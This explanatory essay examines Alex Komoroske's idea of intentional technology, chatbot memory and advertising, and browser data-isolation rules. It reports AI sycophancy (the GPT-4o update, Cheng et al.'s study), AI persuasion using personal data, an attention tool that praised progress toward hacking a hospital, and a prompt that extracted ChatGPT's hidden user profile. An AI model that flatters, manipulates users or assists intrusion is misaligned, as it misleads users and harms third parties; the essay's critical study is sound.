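# Alex Komoroske on intentional technology: software that serves what its users mean to do

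## What Komoroske means by intentional technology

Alex Komoroske, a former executive at Google and Stripe, uses the term "intentional technology" for software that serves what a person means to do, rather than the person's impulses or the revenue of the company behind it. Social media and video services choose what to show by predicting what each user will click on, watch or reply to, and critics have long argued that these predictions reflect people's weaknesses better than their aims. Komoroske extends this criticism to AI assistants, which can learn far more about a user than a feed can. He sees AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the right goals, as largely a question of whom an assistant works for and who holds the information it has about its user.

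Garfield, in *AI Doesn't Have To Be This Way feat. Alex Komoroske*, says Komoroske spent 13 years at Google, working on Search, augmented reality and Chrome's web platform, and then led corporate strategy at the payments company Stripe. He then founded Common Tools with Bernhard Seefeld. The company builds software on the principles he argues for, so he stands to gain if people accept them.

Komoroske set the idea out in mid-2025 in weekly notes, a long interview and two essays, one on chatbot memory and one on browser security. He publishes the notes, *Bits and Bobs*, in a public document, and describes collecting ideas from conversations during the week, then spending a few hours drawing insights from them. The notes are aphoristic, often a line or two per thought, with little argument connecting them. Every's *Transcript* of a July 2025 interview with Dan Shipper, the media company's chief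 executive, gives a more connected account. Komoroske was still presenting these ideas in November 2026, in a live conversation with the publisher Tim O'Reilly (O'Reilly, *Resonant Computing and Common Fabric*, 2026).

### The definition and its four components

Komoroske defines intentional technology at the start of *Bits and Bobs 5/12/25* (2025), his notes of 12 May 2025. He asks for technology "perfectly aligned with my intentions". It should optimise for him and nobody else, least of all a corporation, and follow what he intends to do, which may differ from what he does. The technology must therefore be loyal to the user and also serve the user's intentions, and it could do either without the other. A subscription app with no advertisers could loyally serve a user's bad habit, and a company could learn a customer's highest aspirations and use them to sell things.

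The word "perfectly" in this definition should not be read too strictly. Near the end of the same notes, Komoroske calls perfection a "smuggled infinity", an impossible standard that enters an argument unnoticed and is useful mainly for rallying people. The definition works better as a goal to move toward than as a requirement that software must fully meet.

In the Every interview he lists four components:

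- **Human-centred.** The system revolves around one person and that person's intentions, and not around a corporation.
- **Private by design.** Only the user can see the data, take it elsewhere or let others see it. Komoroske would enforce this with confidential computing, which runs software in encrypted memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read.
- **Prosocial.** The system helps people live as part of a society and does not leave each on "a little island".
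- **Open-ended.** Users can build new things within it, without waiting for a product manager to approve a feature.

He adds that users should pay for the computing they use, since a free service works for whoever does pay. He considers payment necessary but not sufficient, because a company can still try to make its subscribers dependent. The prosocial component fits poorly with the definition. It is unclear why a tool that optimises only for its user would take the user's neighbours into account, unless caring about them is already among the user's intentions.

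Komoroske blames the current state of technology on ordinary business incentives. An aggregator is a company that gathers most of a service's users in one place, so that suppliers have to come to it. Aggregators benefit from engagement maximization, which means designing a product to increase the time, clicks or return visits it gets. He calls this the default path for a technology company and says he would do the same in OpenAI's position.

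Komoroske also thinks that if people can switch between several models, the alignment of any one of them matters less than who controls the user's context. By context he means the personal information, history and memories that a system draws on when it answers that user. He separates this from the model, which by itself remembers nothing between queries. AI researchers, by contrast, mostly locate the alignment problem in the goals and biases that a model acquires in training. Komoroske's argument holds only to the extent that the models have different faults.

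### Wanting and wanting to want

A woman might follow columnists from both parties because she means to understand people she disagrees with. But when she is tired in the evening, she skips the columns, opens posts that ridicule the other side, and writes angry replies to posts that ridicule hers.

A feed that learns from her clicks will show her more ridicule, because it follows her revealed preference, what her behaviour suggests she wants. Suppose the feed instead ranks posts by her stated preference, which she gives by answering after each post whether she would like more of the same. She says no to the insults aimed at her own side, but she may well also say no to the civil column against her views, because reading it is unpleasant. The feed becomes calmer but more one-sided. A feed that served her reflective intention, what she would choose to pursue after thinking about it, would drop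 the ridicule and keep the column.

In the interview, Komoroske lists intentions of his own that resemble hers: spending time with his family, having new experiences, and reading views he disagrees with. He says technology companies go after "what you want, not what you want to want".

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave that phrase its standard analysis in a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as the wish not to crave the drug. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for cases in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. His unwilling addict has a second-order volition because he wants to act on his desire to abstain, but he takes the drug anyway. The woman's angry replies express a first-order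 desire that she acted on, while her wish to be someone who reads her opponents is a second-order volition. Her ratings of individual posts still express first-order desires, though she reports them after a moment's more thought.

Komoroske's idea closely matches Frankfurt's, though he mentions Frankfurt in neither the May notes nor the interview. If he borrowed the idea, he left out part of it. Frankfurt was explaining what it is to have a free will, and he allowed that people can form second-order volitions carelessly, so nothing in his account makes the higher want the wiser one.

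Regret doesn't prove that the lower want has taken over, either. Cosmos Institute's *What You Want To Want*, which applies Frankfurt to phones, cites a survey of more than 3,000 students in which 74% had tried to cut their phone use. But the essay argues that people also say they want to sleep more and drink less, and nobody treats every such shortfall as addiction. Many people can change their behaviour by deleting an app. Komoroske writes that no one intends to get stuck in a "doom scroll loop". That is probably true, but it is less clear that no one intends to scroll for half an hour, which a tired person might defend the next morning.

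### Evidence for the gap

People choose to follow angry accounts, so angry feeds alone would not show that ranking algorithms depart from what users want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter, now X, to separate the algorithm's effect from users' choices of whom to follow. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without labels showing which feed each came from. The final version of the paper appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2025.

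The engagement ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after seeing the algorithm's selections (by 0.17 standard deviations). They also rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

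This is the kind of gap Komoroske describes, but it is modest and appears in political tweets. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations.

Milli and colleagues then built the feed that critics of engagement tend to ask for. They scored each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers (yes, indifferent or no) and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, sadness and partisanship. Almost all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, so the woman with the columnists would have lost her columns. The feed showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side.

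The pool was small, and engagement ranking had picked half of it, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to keep. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced the hostility without narrowing the feed. Even so, the result is evidence against simply replacing clicks with ratings. It also supports Komoroske's choice of "want to want" over stated preference, though that choice makes his target harder to measure.

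A later study comes nearer to measuring it. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and compared their answers with the values expressed by posts in their feeds. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts correlated negatively with their values (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

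Replies are a likely cause. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values but often replied to posts that didn't, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational so far, so Epstein and colleagues call for a causal test.

### A tool that holds people to their word

If the gap exists, software might help close it. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a program built to do this, called the Intent Assistant. The user types in an intention, such as "study", and a language model asks up to two questions to make it more specific. Every two seconds, the model compares a screenshot with the intention and scores the mismatch from 0 to 1. If the score stays at 0.5 or more for four seconds, the program shows a polite reminder and repeats it every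 30 seconds until the user goes back to the task. The program then shows a line of praise.

Twenty-two students and job-seekers used it and two comparison programs for a week each, in random order. One comparison program only logged activity, and the other asked users to state an intention and repeated it every 25 minutes.

| Measure | Logging only | Simple reminder | Intent Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
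| Share of time off task, as a language model judged it | n/a | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| Self-rated match with intention (1–5) | n/a | 4.23 | 4.44 |
| Self-rated immersion in the task (1–5) | 2.90 | 3.34 | 3.74 |
| Workflow score (1–5, lower means more disruption) | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.09 |

The off-task figure is somewhat suspect because the judge used the same scoring method as the assistant, so participants were in effect learning to satisfy that method. Participants' own ratings also favored the assistant, though its gain over the simple reminder was small. The reminder accounted for more than half of the improvement in immersion over logging alone, and participants described typing out a goal as a decision in itself. On a broader scale of how well the program supported their intentions, the assistant's lead over the reminder was not statistically significant.

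The assistant also falls well short of Komoroske's full definition. It sent screenshots to a cloud service, and one participant switched it off when making payments. When Choi and colleagues gave it the intention of hacking into a hospital server, it praised progress towards the goal and treated an ethics lesson as a distraction. Software can follow a stated intention without protecting privacy or showing concern for other people, which is some reason to think that the other components of Komoroske's definition matter.

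### Who decides which want is the intention

Suppose a student types "study" and an hour later opens a chat window because a friend is in trouble. The assistant can't tell a change of mind from a lapse by what is on the screen, so it has to choose between the student's earlier intention and the current one, and it follows the earlier one. Any system that serves reflective intentions faces this choice. The more it infers for itself what people intend, the closer it comes to paternalism, overriding their choices for their own good.

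Outside observers may be poor judges of what a user really wants. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog argues that people see an addict's craving as foreign to her true self because it is a craving for heroin, not because she rejects it, which is the usual explanation. If so, a designer who tries to work out which of a user's wants is the real one will tend to pick the one the designer approves of. Researchers at Northwestern University (2026) tested a feed that demoted toxic posts and very prolific posters, and found that it reduced exposure to toxic content while people enjoyed the platform as much as before. Few would object to that feed, but its designers had still decided what counted as an improvement.

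Komoroske argues strongly against paternalism. In *Bits and Bobs 5/12/25*, he writes that different people would want different things, and that what matters is that each lives closer to their own aspirations. He distrusts AI with a personality because it could come to dominate his own, and he would prefer intelligence to be a material, like water, with no aims of its own. But a feed that puts the column above the ridicule has ranked the woman's wants, whether or not it has a personality.

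His best example avoids the difficulty because he ranks his own desires. A chatbot he likes keeps telling him how astute he is, and he says in the Every interview, "I don't want to want that, but that's what I want." Komoroske offers no rule for telling which systems are paternalistic, but help of this sort does not seem so as long as the user has set the goal, can see how the system interprets it and can withdraw it at once. The Intent Assistant roughly meets that standard, since users can dismiss its reminders and correct its judgments. A system that infers a person's aspirations from years of private context and rearranges what they see without telling them does not meet it, even if they own it and pay for it.

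### Whether the intention comes first

Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, raises a deeper difficulty in *Intention Is All You Need* (Sarkar, 2024). He argues against the idea that people using generative AI need only say what they want. He was writing about programming, before Komoroske's notes appeared, but his two-part argument also applies to intentional technology.

Komoroske argues that generative AI supplies intentions as well as carrying them out, and that it supplies similar ones to everybody, which he calls mechanised convergence. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser with 293 people, writers who saw even one AI-generated idea produced stories closer to the average of the others. Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 management consultants and found that most of those with ChatGPT kept around 90% of its text, and that their ideas varied less. Both experiments measured what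 people produced, and people with different aims can produce similar work. Jakesch and colleagues measured opinions, which are closer to aims. They found that writing with a model that favoured one opinion shifted the opinions their 1,506 participants gave in a survey afterwards. All three studies used models that are now several generations old, so the size of the effects may have changed.

The other part is that intentions, on this view, form through constraint and resistance. A carpenter discovers what to make partly by working against the grain of the wood, and a programmer exploring a problem often learns the goal only by trying to reach it. If a tool removes that resistance, people may lose the chance to form intentions. Sarkar favours AI that acts as a critic or provocateur.

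For Komoroske, this is a more serious problem than the worry about paternalism. If a tool helps form the wants its owner then uses to judge it, alignment with those wants is too easy to mean much. The owner could reflect sincerely and endorse the result even though the tool had steered them.

His statements suggest a reply. He tells Shipper that the default course for AI leads to a humanity that is passive and no longer learning or growing, and Every's *He’s Building AI for the Person You Want to Become* presents his project as AI that could help people grow. In the May notes he calls chatbots machines for generating confirmation bias, and argues that evidence against a person's view of the world has to come from outside it. He also quotes with approval an essay by Brendan McCord, which warns that systems promising efficiency can weaken our capacity for "self-authorship". He proposes keeping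 context separate from any one model so that people don't all converge on a single world view. On this reading, an intentional tool would sometimes resist its users because they intend it to.

That answers part of the objection, but switching models protects against convergence only if the models steer people differently. Much of what Komoroske hopes for would also remove effort. In the same notes, he imagines software that assembles itself around what a person wants at that moment, and a system that organises people's lives without their having to learn any method. In his account, software offers resistance when the user already wants it, as he and the woman with the columnists do. Someone who has never wished to hear the other side would get a tool that serves them faithfully without ever presenting it.

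## ChatGPT's memory and the question of whom an assistant serves

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted in *The Gentle Singularity* that AI would transform society gradually and mostly for the better. He gives social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they exploit people's short-term preferences at the expense of their long-term ones. He also wants superintelligence to be "cheap, widely available, and not too concentrated". Komoroske agrees that AI will transform society but disagrees with Altman about how it should. In a reply published by Techdirt the same month, *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, he objects that Altman leaves out who will distribute and control the technology. OpenAI already ran the dominant consumer chatbot and hoped to turn it into a "super-assistant". Komoroske compares such a system to a benevolent dictator,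 because even if its maker means well, nobody else can correct it when it goes wrong.

### Two layers

Komoroske's separation of context from the model follows from how assistants are built. The model stores nothing about the user, so the application keeps the context and adds pieces of it to each query. If a vegetarian asks for a dinner recipe, the application can include the user's diet in the query, and the model seems to remember it.

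A user can replace one model that has no memory with another, but their context accumulates in one place, so Komoroske thinks the main alignment problem lies where that context is kept. *Bits and Bobs 7/28/25* (2025), a later set of his notes, adds that model makers' incentives matter little "if and only if" people mostly reach the models through software those makers don't own. ChatGPT doesn't meet this condition, because OpenAI supplies the model, the memory and the application. In the Techdirt essay, he concedes that centralised models may be unavoidable because of what they cost to build, but he objects to bundling them with everyone's personal history.

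### Dossiers

Komoroske calls the context a company keeps about its users a dossier. "A dossier is not for you; it is about you," he writes. In *Bits and Bobs 5/12/25* he adds that a dossier makes a person understandable to a bureaucracy. Context that works for the user might contain the same facts, but the user would decide who could see them and for what purpose.

In the Every interview, Komoroske says that when ChatGPT gained the ability to draw on old chats, he asked it what it knew about him. Its answer included the starting salary at his company, which he had mentioned six months earlier while working out a signing bonus. He imagines someone confiding in a chatbot as they would in a therapist, then using it in front of their boss and having it bring up what they said.

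The salary is a poor example of a dossier, though, because OpenAI gained nothing by bringing it up. The mistake was to bring a fact from one setting into another, and a private assistant that worked only for Komoroske could do the same in front of a colleague. A better example is the hidden profile that the programmer Simon Willison extracted from ChatGPT with a special prompt. It included the share of his recent conversations that the system had classed as bad, which was plainly not there for his benefit.

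### Why an assistant might turn against its user

Komoroske argues that ChatGPT's memory makes it harder to leave, because each stored conversation makes it more useful and makes a rival, which would start from nothing, less attractive. A company in that position earns more if people come back more often, so it has a reason to tell them what they like to hear. What it knows about each person also helps it steer them. Komoroske tells Shipper that language models can work out "exactly how to land a particular message for you". That message might promote a more expensive subscription or a partner's product.

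None of this requires bad intentions. Komoroske writes that people at OpenAI sincerely want to build beneficial AI, and that "structural incentives have their own gravity".

The evidence is mixed on whether knowing about people helps an assistant steer them. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it had 81% higher odds than a human of increasing the opponent's agreement with its side. Without those facts it had no clear advantage. But Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults and found that personalisation added less than a percentage point. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it well, mattered far more. Neither experiment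 gave the models anything like years of private conversation, but the larger one suggests that a company could build a persuasive assistant without keeping personal information about its users.

Komoroske also bases his argument on who runs the chatbots. In the interview he says that former Facebook executives run three of the four big ones, and in his May notes he says they run all four. Three is defensible for mid-2025. OpenAI had just hired Fidji Simo, who once ran the Facebook app, to lead its applications. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, was head of product at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and Meta had its own chatbot. But Josh Woodward, who ran Google's Gemini app, had made his career at Google. The count also treats product heads as the people in charge, and it has been little help in predicting what the companies would do, since OpenAI went on to sell advertising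 and Anthropic did not.

### ChatGPT as AOL

Komoroske hopes that ChatGPT's dominance will pass. He compares it with AOL, the service that brought much of America online in the 1990s. AOL had its own chat rooms and content, but it also let its customers out onto the web, which nobody controlled and eventually outgrew AOL. Similarly, ChatGPT would introduce people to language models, and an open system built on the same models would then overtake it. He thinks it was lucky that OpenAI sold other companies access to its models before it launched ChatGPT, because competitors then had to do the same.

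He admits that this may be only a hope, and it is in tension with his argument about memory. By his account, people who leave ChatGPT lose its detailed understanding of their lives, which is more than the email address and habits people lost when they left AOL. If memory makes leaving as hard as he says, ChatGPT should be harder to displace than AOL was.

### The forecast and the record

The Techdirt essay predicts that memory and personalisation will come first, then subtle steering toward sponsored content, and finally imperceptible nudges toward behaviour that benefits the platform.

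The first stage had already begun. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT could save facts starting in April 2024 and draw on past chats starting in April 2025. In 2026 OpenAI introduced a system that reads a user's conversations in the background and keeps revising what it remembers.

Advertising came to ChatGPT eight months after the essay. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a trial on 9 February for American adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. OpenAI matched ads to the current topic, the user's past chats and the ads they had responded to before. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August. It had reached 89 countries by October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Altman had once called the idea dystopian,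 and The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* links the change to the cost of infrastructure. That is good evidence for Komoroske's view that incentives can outweigh intentions.

But OpenAI labels the ads and keeps them apart from the answers, which it says they do not influence, so what it describes is not subtle steering. Advertisers see total views and clicks but not conversations. OpenAI keeps ads away from health, mental health and politics, although the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, in *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, doubts that ChatGPT can reliably recognise a sensitive topic. Free users can refuse ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, OpenAI asks permission before personalising ads and otherwise uses only the current topic, rough location and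 device type. How much of a user's history the system uses depends on the country and the user's settings.

By December 2026, no public evidence had shown that advertising alters ChatGPT's answers. But Komoroske predicted nudges that nobody would notice, which makes the lack of evidence less telling. An outside audit comparing answers with and without advertisers would be a better test.

The advertising has become more ambitious. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, says the system selects ads by "expected relevance and outcomes". Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets the user's intent over several turns of conversation. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an ad talk to a chatbot sponsored by a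 business. These agents work for the business, and users meet them where they are used to getting advice.

OpenAI says its answers will always remain independent. Komoroske wrote in his July notes that no one can be trusted to make promises for an organisation that may outlast their role in it. This is a reason for caution about promises from OpenAI and from his own company.

### Seeing the file and moving it

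In May 2025 Komoroske wrote that ChatGPT kept a dossier on him that he couldn't see. That is now only partly true. According to OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can read and correct a summary of what the system remembers, and look up some of the sources behind a personalised answer. They can also confine memory to a single project, which would have solved the problem with the salary.

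The same page says that the summary may omit details and that the list of sources may be incomplete. Users can now read a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about them, but they still can't read the full record. Telling ChatGPT not to mention something again doesn't delete the original information. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that inferences made in the background are harder to check than the old list of notes.

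Moving accumulated context to another assistant has also become easier. Anthropic offers a prompt that users can paste into another assistant to get a list of what it has stored about them, which they can then paste into Claude. Google has added a similar import to Gemini. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, therefore overstates the problem in saying that people cannot take their context to a rival provider. The method closely resembles the prompt in Komoroske's May notes for extracting his dossier, and it has the same weakness, since it transfers only what the old assistant lists. It also falls short of his standard that no company should be able to read the context.

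### What the companies say

OpenAI's advertising principles, published in January 2026, state that the company does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. When OpenAI launched its video app Sora in September 2025, Altman wrote that the app should help users achieve their long-term goals. He added that if someone truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI would help with that too, because it did not want to be paternalistic. Komoroske also opposes paternalism, so he can hardly dispute the principle, but he can object that a company which gains from the scrolling is a poor judge of what its users truly want.

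Anthropic's reply is closer to Komoroske's own view. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. It accepts reliance on Claude when the person "would endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. This standard is very nearly what Komoroske means by reflective intention, but Anthropic tries to instil it in the model, which he considers the less important layer. The constitution is also a statement of aims, so evidence of how models behave has to come from elsewhere.

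### Flattery and payment

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it praised nearly anything they said. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025), it explained that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, combined with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. ChatGPT's memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

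ChatGPT carried no advertising at the time. The immediate cause was that OpenAI had trained the model on what its users approved of.

Shipper finds the episode encouraging, because people revolted against the flattery as they never did against Facebook's feed. Komoroske answers that they noticed only because it was egregious. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) gives him some support. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a flattering or a more critical reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with one of two versions of a chatbot. Those who got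 the flattering version were 25% more convinced they were in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated flattering replies about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the flattering model again.

This complicates the idea that users should pay. Go plan subscribers pay and still see ads, which supports Komoroske's warning that payment is not enough. But even without ads, companies would have a reason to make chatbots flatter people, since users who enjoy praise also renew their subscriptions. Claude, for example, has no ads but keeps calling Komoroske astute.

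One advantage of a flat subscription is that the company earns nothing from an extra hour of use and has to pay for the computing. But Komoroske predicts in *Bits and Bobs 7/28/25* that flat prices won't last and that people will buy credits in advance. A company that sells credits earns more when customers use its product more, much as a company funded by advertising does.

Charging for an assistant also excludes people who can't afford it. In the same notes, Komoroske suggests that a really useful tool might start at $200 a month, and he worries that the rich will pull ahead by buying better AI. OpenAI defends its ads as a way to pay for free access, and more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. Komoroske has a good argument that an assistant should work for whoever uses it, but at $200 a month most of those people would go without one.

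### Whether the model can be set aside

Komoroske's case for focusing on context depends on models being roughly interchangeable, and they are nearly so in capability. In *How we'll fight the platform war against Big AI*, Dash (2026) estimates that free and open models trail the leading ones by about six months. He also reports that businesses already switch between providers routinely, although the tools for doing so are still too clumsy for most consumers.

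Switching between similarly capable models won't necessarily protect users. All 11 models in Cheng's study flattered users, so someone who moved from one to another would still have been flattered. Those models are old now, but the pressure to win users' approval remains.

Other faults are specific to one model, and switching helps only if the user notices them. The April 2025 update made GPT-4o more flattering, but the users in OpenAI's small trial seemed to like it, so they would have had little reason to switch.

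Private context would not have prevented the flattery, which came mainly from how OpenAI had trained the model. Komoroske's preference for many models could help a little, since someone who gives two models the same task may notice the difference, but the alignment of each model would still be important.

### People outside the conversation

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) treats alignment as a relationship among the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of them over another. Komoroske is mostly concerned with technology that favours developers over users. But an assistant can also unduly favour its user over everyone else, and one that optimises only for its user will do so whenever that user means harm. The Intent Assistant, which praised progress toward hacking a hospital, is a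 small example.

The harm can be ordinary. When Cheng's participants became less willing to make amends, this harmed friends and partners who had never used the chatbot. A person's context also includes information about other people. The salary that startled Komoroske also concerned his employees, and anyone who connects an inbox to an assistant gives it other people's messages. Komoroske writes that users should own their context, but that doesn't settle what they may do with the parts that concern someone else.

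Much of the protection for outsiders currently comes from model developers. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to weigh harm to third parties even when the user wants the help. OpenAI reserves a limited right to use context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, even if the user has turned memory off. By Komoroske's standards this is an intrusion, but it could protect someone the user intends to hurt. If no company could read the context, that check would disappear, and outsiders would depend more on the model refusing to help, and therefore on the values its developer trained into it.

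Stanger shares most of Komoroske's objections to centralised AI, and she also wants context to be private and portable. But she argues that a system this powerful can't be open, anonymous and safe for everyone at once, and she would make people prove who they are before using its most dangerous capabilities. The Techdirt essay proposes no comparable limit.

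## The browser's isolation rule and the system Komoroske would put in its place

Apple and Google held people's photos, mail and calendars long before ChatGPT began to remember their conversations. In *Why Aggregators Ate the Internet*, Komoroske (2025) blames much of this concentration of data on a security rule that browsers adopted in the 1990s, which he calls the same-origin paradigm. He would replace it with rules attached to the data. His company, Common Tools, is trying to build such a system.

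### Origins and the iron triangle

An origin is roughly a website's domain, or more exactly the combination of protocol, host name and port number. A page from one origin can't normally read data belonging to another. In the interview with Every, Komoroske describes how this rule developed in stages. Early web servers sent everybody the same page. Then browsers gained cookies, small pieces of data that a site leaves on a visitor's computer so it can recognise them later. Browsers had to decide which sites would get a cookie back, and the simplest answer was the site that had set it. JavaScript later let pages run programs and store data, and browsers separated sites in much the same way. Without that separation, a program on any page could have read a bank statement open in another window.

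Komoroske considers this a good rule for trying new things, because a stranger's site has no information about the person who clicks on its link. But he objects that once people put data into a site, its owner can send that data anywhere. From this he derives the iron triangle, the claim that present systems can safely allow any two of untrusted code (software that nobody has decided to trust), sensitive data and network access, but not all three.

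| Arrangement | Untrusted code | Sensitive data | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Yes | No, until the user supplies it | Yes |
| App from an app store | No, the store reviews it | Yes | Yes |
| Program cut off from the network | Yes | Yes | No |

App stores let one company decide what people may install, and Komoroske complains that the company also takes a 30% cut. Cutting a program off from the network is safe but limits what it can do. A photo organiser written by a stranger could sort private pictures on a disconnected computer, but it couldn't share an album.

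### How a trip ends up at Google

Komoroske imagines planning a trip with flights in email, a hotel confirmation in another app, restaurant tips in a Google document and a calendar somewhere else. The traveller has to copy details from one to the next. If she gives Google access to everything, she no longer has to copy, and Google is also the easiest choice for sharing the plan with her companions. The service with the most data becomes the most useful, which brings it more users and more data. Komoroske calls this the aggregation ratchet. An earlier note, Bits and Bobs' *The same origin model is too coarse* (2024), describes the mechanism more exactly. When a task crosses between origins several times, those crossings tend to be removed, and removing one means moving the data.

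He expects AI to increase the pressure to keep data in one place, because an assistant that sees a person's calendar, mail and documents together can plan their day, while one that sees only fragments can give only generic advice. AI also makes software cheap enough to write for a single user, but if each new tool isolates its data, people will have to copy more of it between tools.

Techdirt's *How One 1990s Browser Decision Created Big Tech’s Data Monopolies* endorses this account but goes too far in calling the rule the "architectural root cause". The endorsement is also not quite independent, since Komoroske (2026), in *Re: Bits and Bobs 1/12/26*, counts Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, among his friends and collaborators.

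The rule applies in the browser, so companies can still combine data on their servers. Gmail and Google Calendar are separate origins, but Google can combine their contents. Separate companies can do this too if the user agrees. OAuth, the standard behind many screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar, gives one service revocable access to specified data held by another. Many startups begin by asking for the user's inbox, and most people don't really care, Komoroske himself tells Shipper, who runs one of those startups. If that is right, fear of sharing data does not hold back many new companies.

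OAuth doesn't resolve the safety complaint, because it controls what data a service can fetch but not what the service does with it afterwards. About 270,000 people installed a Facebook quiz app that could also see their friends' data, and its developer passed information on as many as 87 million users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. When the scandal broke in 2018, Facebook restricted outside developers further, which kept more of the data inside Facebook. Komoroske's theory predicts this sequence well.

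But other causes explain the concentration at least as well. The analyst Ben Thompson argues in his newsletter, Stratechery, that because online distribution is free, the company with the most customers also learns fastest how to improve. downes.ca's *Aggregators aren't open-ended* describes aggregators as monopolies built on network effects. People stay on WhatsApp because their families use it, and they would stay even if they could safely move every message elsewhere. Facebook also bought WhatsApp and Instagram, and Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' devices and browsers. In *Bits and Bobs 7/28/25*, Komoroske attributes OpenAI's power less to its models than to owning the default consumer app.

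Desktop computers offer a rough comparison. Programs on Windows could all open the same files, an arrangement Komoroske praises, yet Microsoft came to dominate both operating systems and office software. The isolation rule probably helps large companies stay ahead in tasks that need many kinds of personal data, most clearly AI assistants. Replacing the rule could help newcomers compete for those tasks, but there is little reason to think that doing so would weaken Facebook's hold on its users.

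### A photo organiser from a stranger

Suppose an unknown developer offers a program that sorts family photos by person and place. Today the owner must either trust that developer indefinitely or do without. Pieced together from the essay and the interview, Komoroske's alternative would work like this:

1. The owner attaches a policy to the photos. One of Komoroske's examples is "Analyze me locally but never transmit me."
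2. The organiser runs in a data centre under confidential computing, whose encrypted memory should keep both the developer and the cloud company from reading the photos. The organiser runs inside a larger program, the runtime, whose code is public.
3. Before the owner's phone releases the photos, it asks for remote attestation. The chip signs a statement containing a fingerprint of the runtime it has loaded, and the phone compares this with the fingerprint of the published version.
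4. The runtime tracks whatever the organiser derives from the photos and checks every outgoing message against the policy. The finished album goes back to the owner. If the organiser tries to send a map service the place where a picture was taken, the runtime stops it.

Nobody has to trust the organiser, because attestation verifies the runtime and the runtime limits what the organiser can do. Komoroske says this breaks the iron triangle, though "loosens" would be more accurate, since the organiser can use the network only for messages that contain nothing from the photos. A hostile program might also hide information in permitted messages, for example by varying when it sends them. Security researchers call this a covert channel, and checking the content of messages doesn't close it.

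The tracking comes from information flow control, a branch of computer security about 50 years old. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example. A user asks an AI agent to answer his mail. Priya has sent him a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written too. Anything the agent writes after reading both messages may go only to people who were entitled to read both:

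{user, Priya} ∩ {user, Marco} = {user}

The agent therefore can't answer Marco without asking the user first. This rule is safe but crude, because it also stops a reply that has nothing to do with sales.

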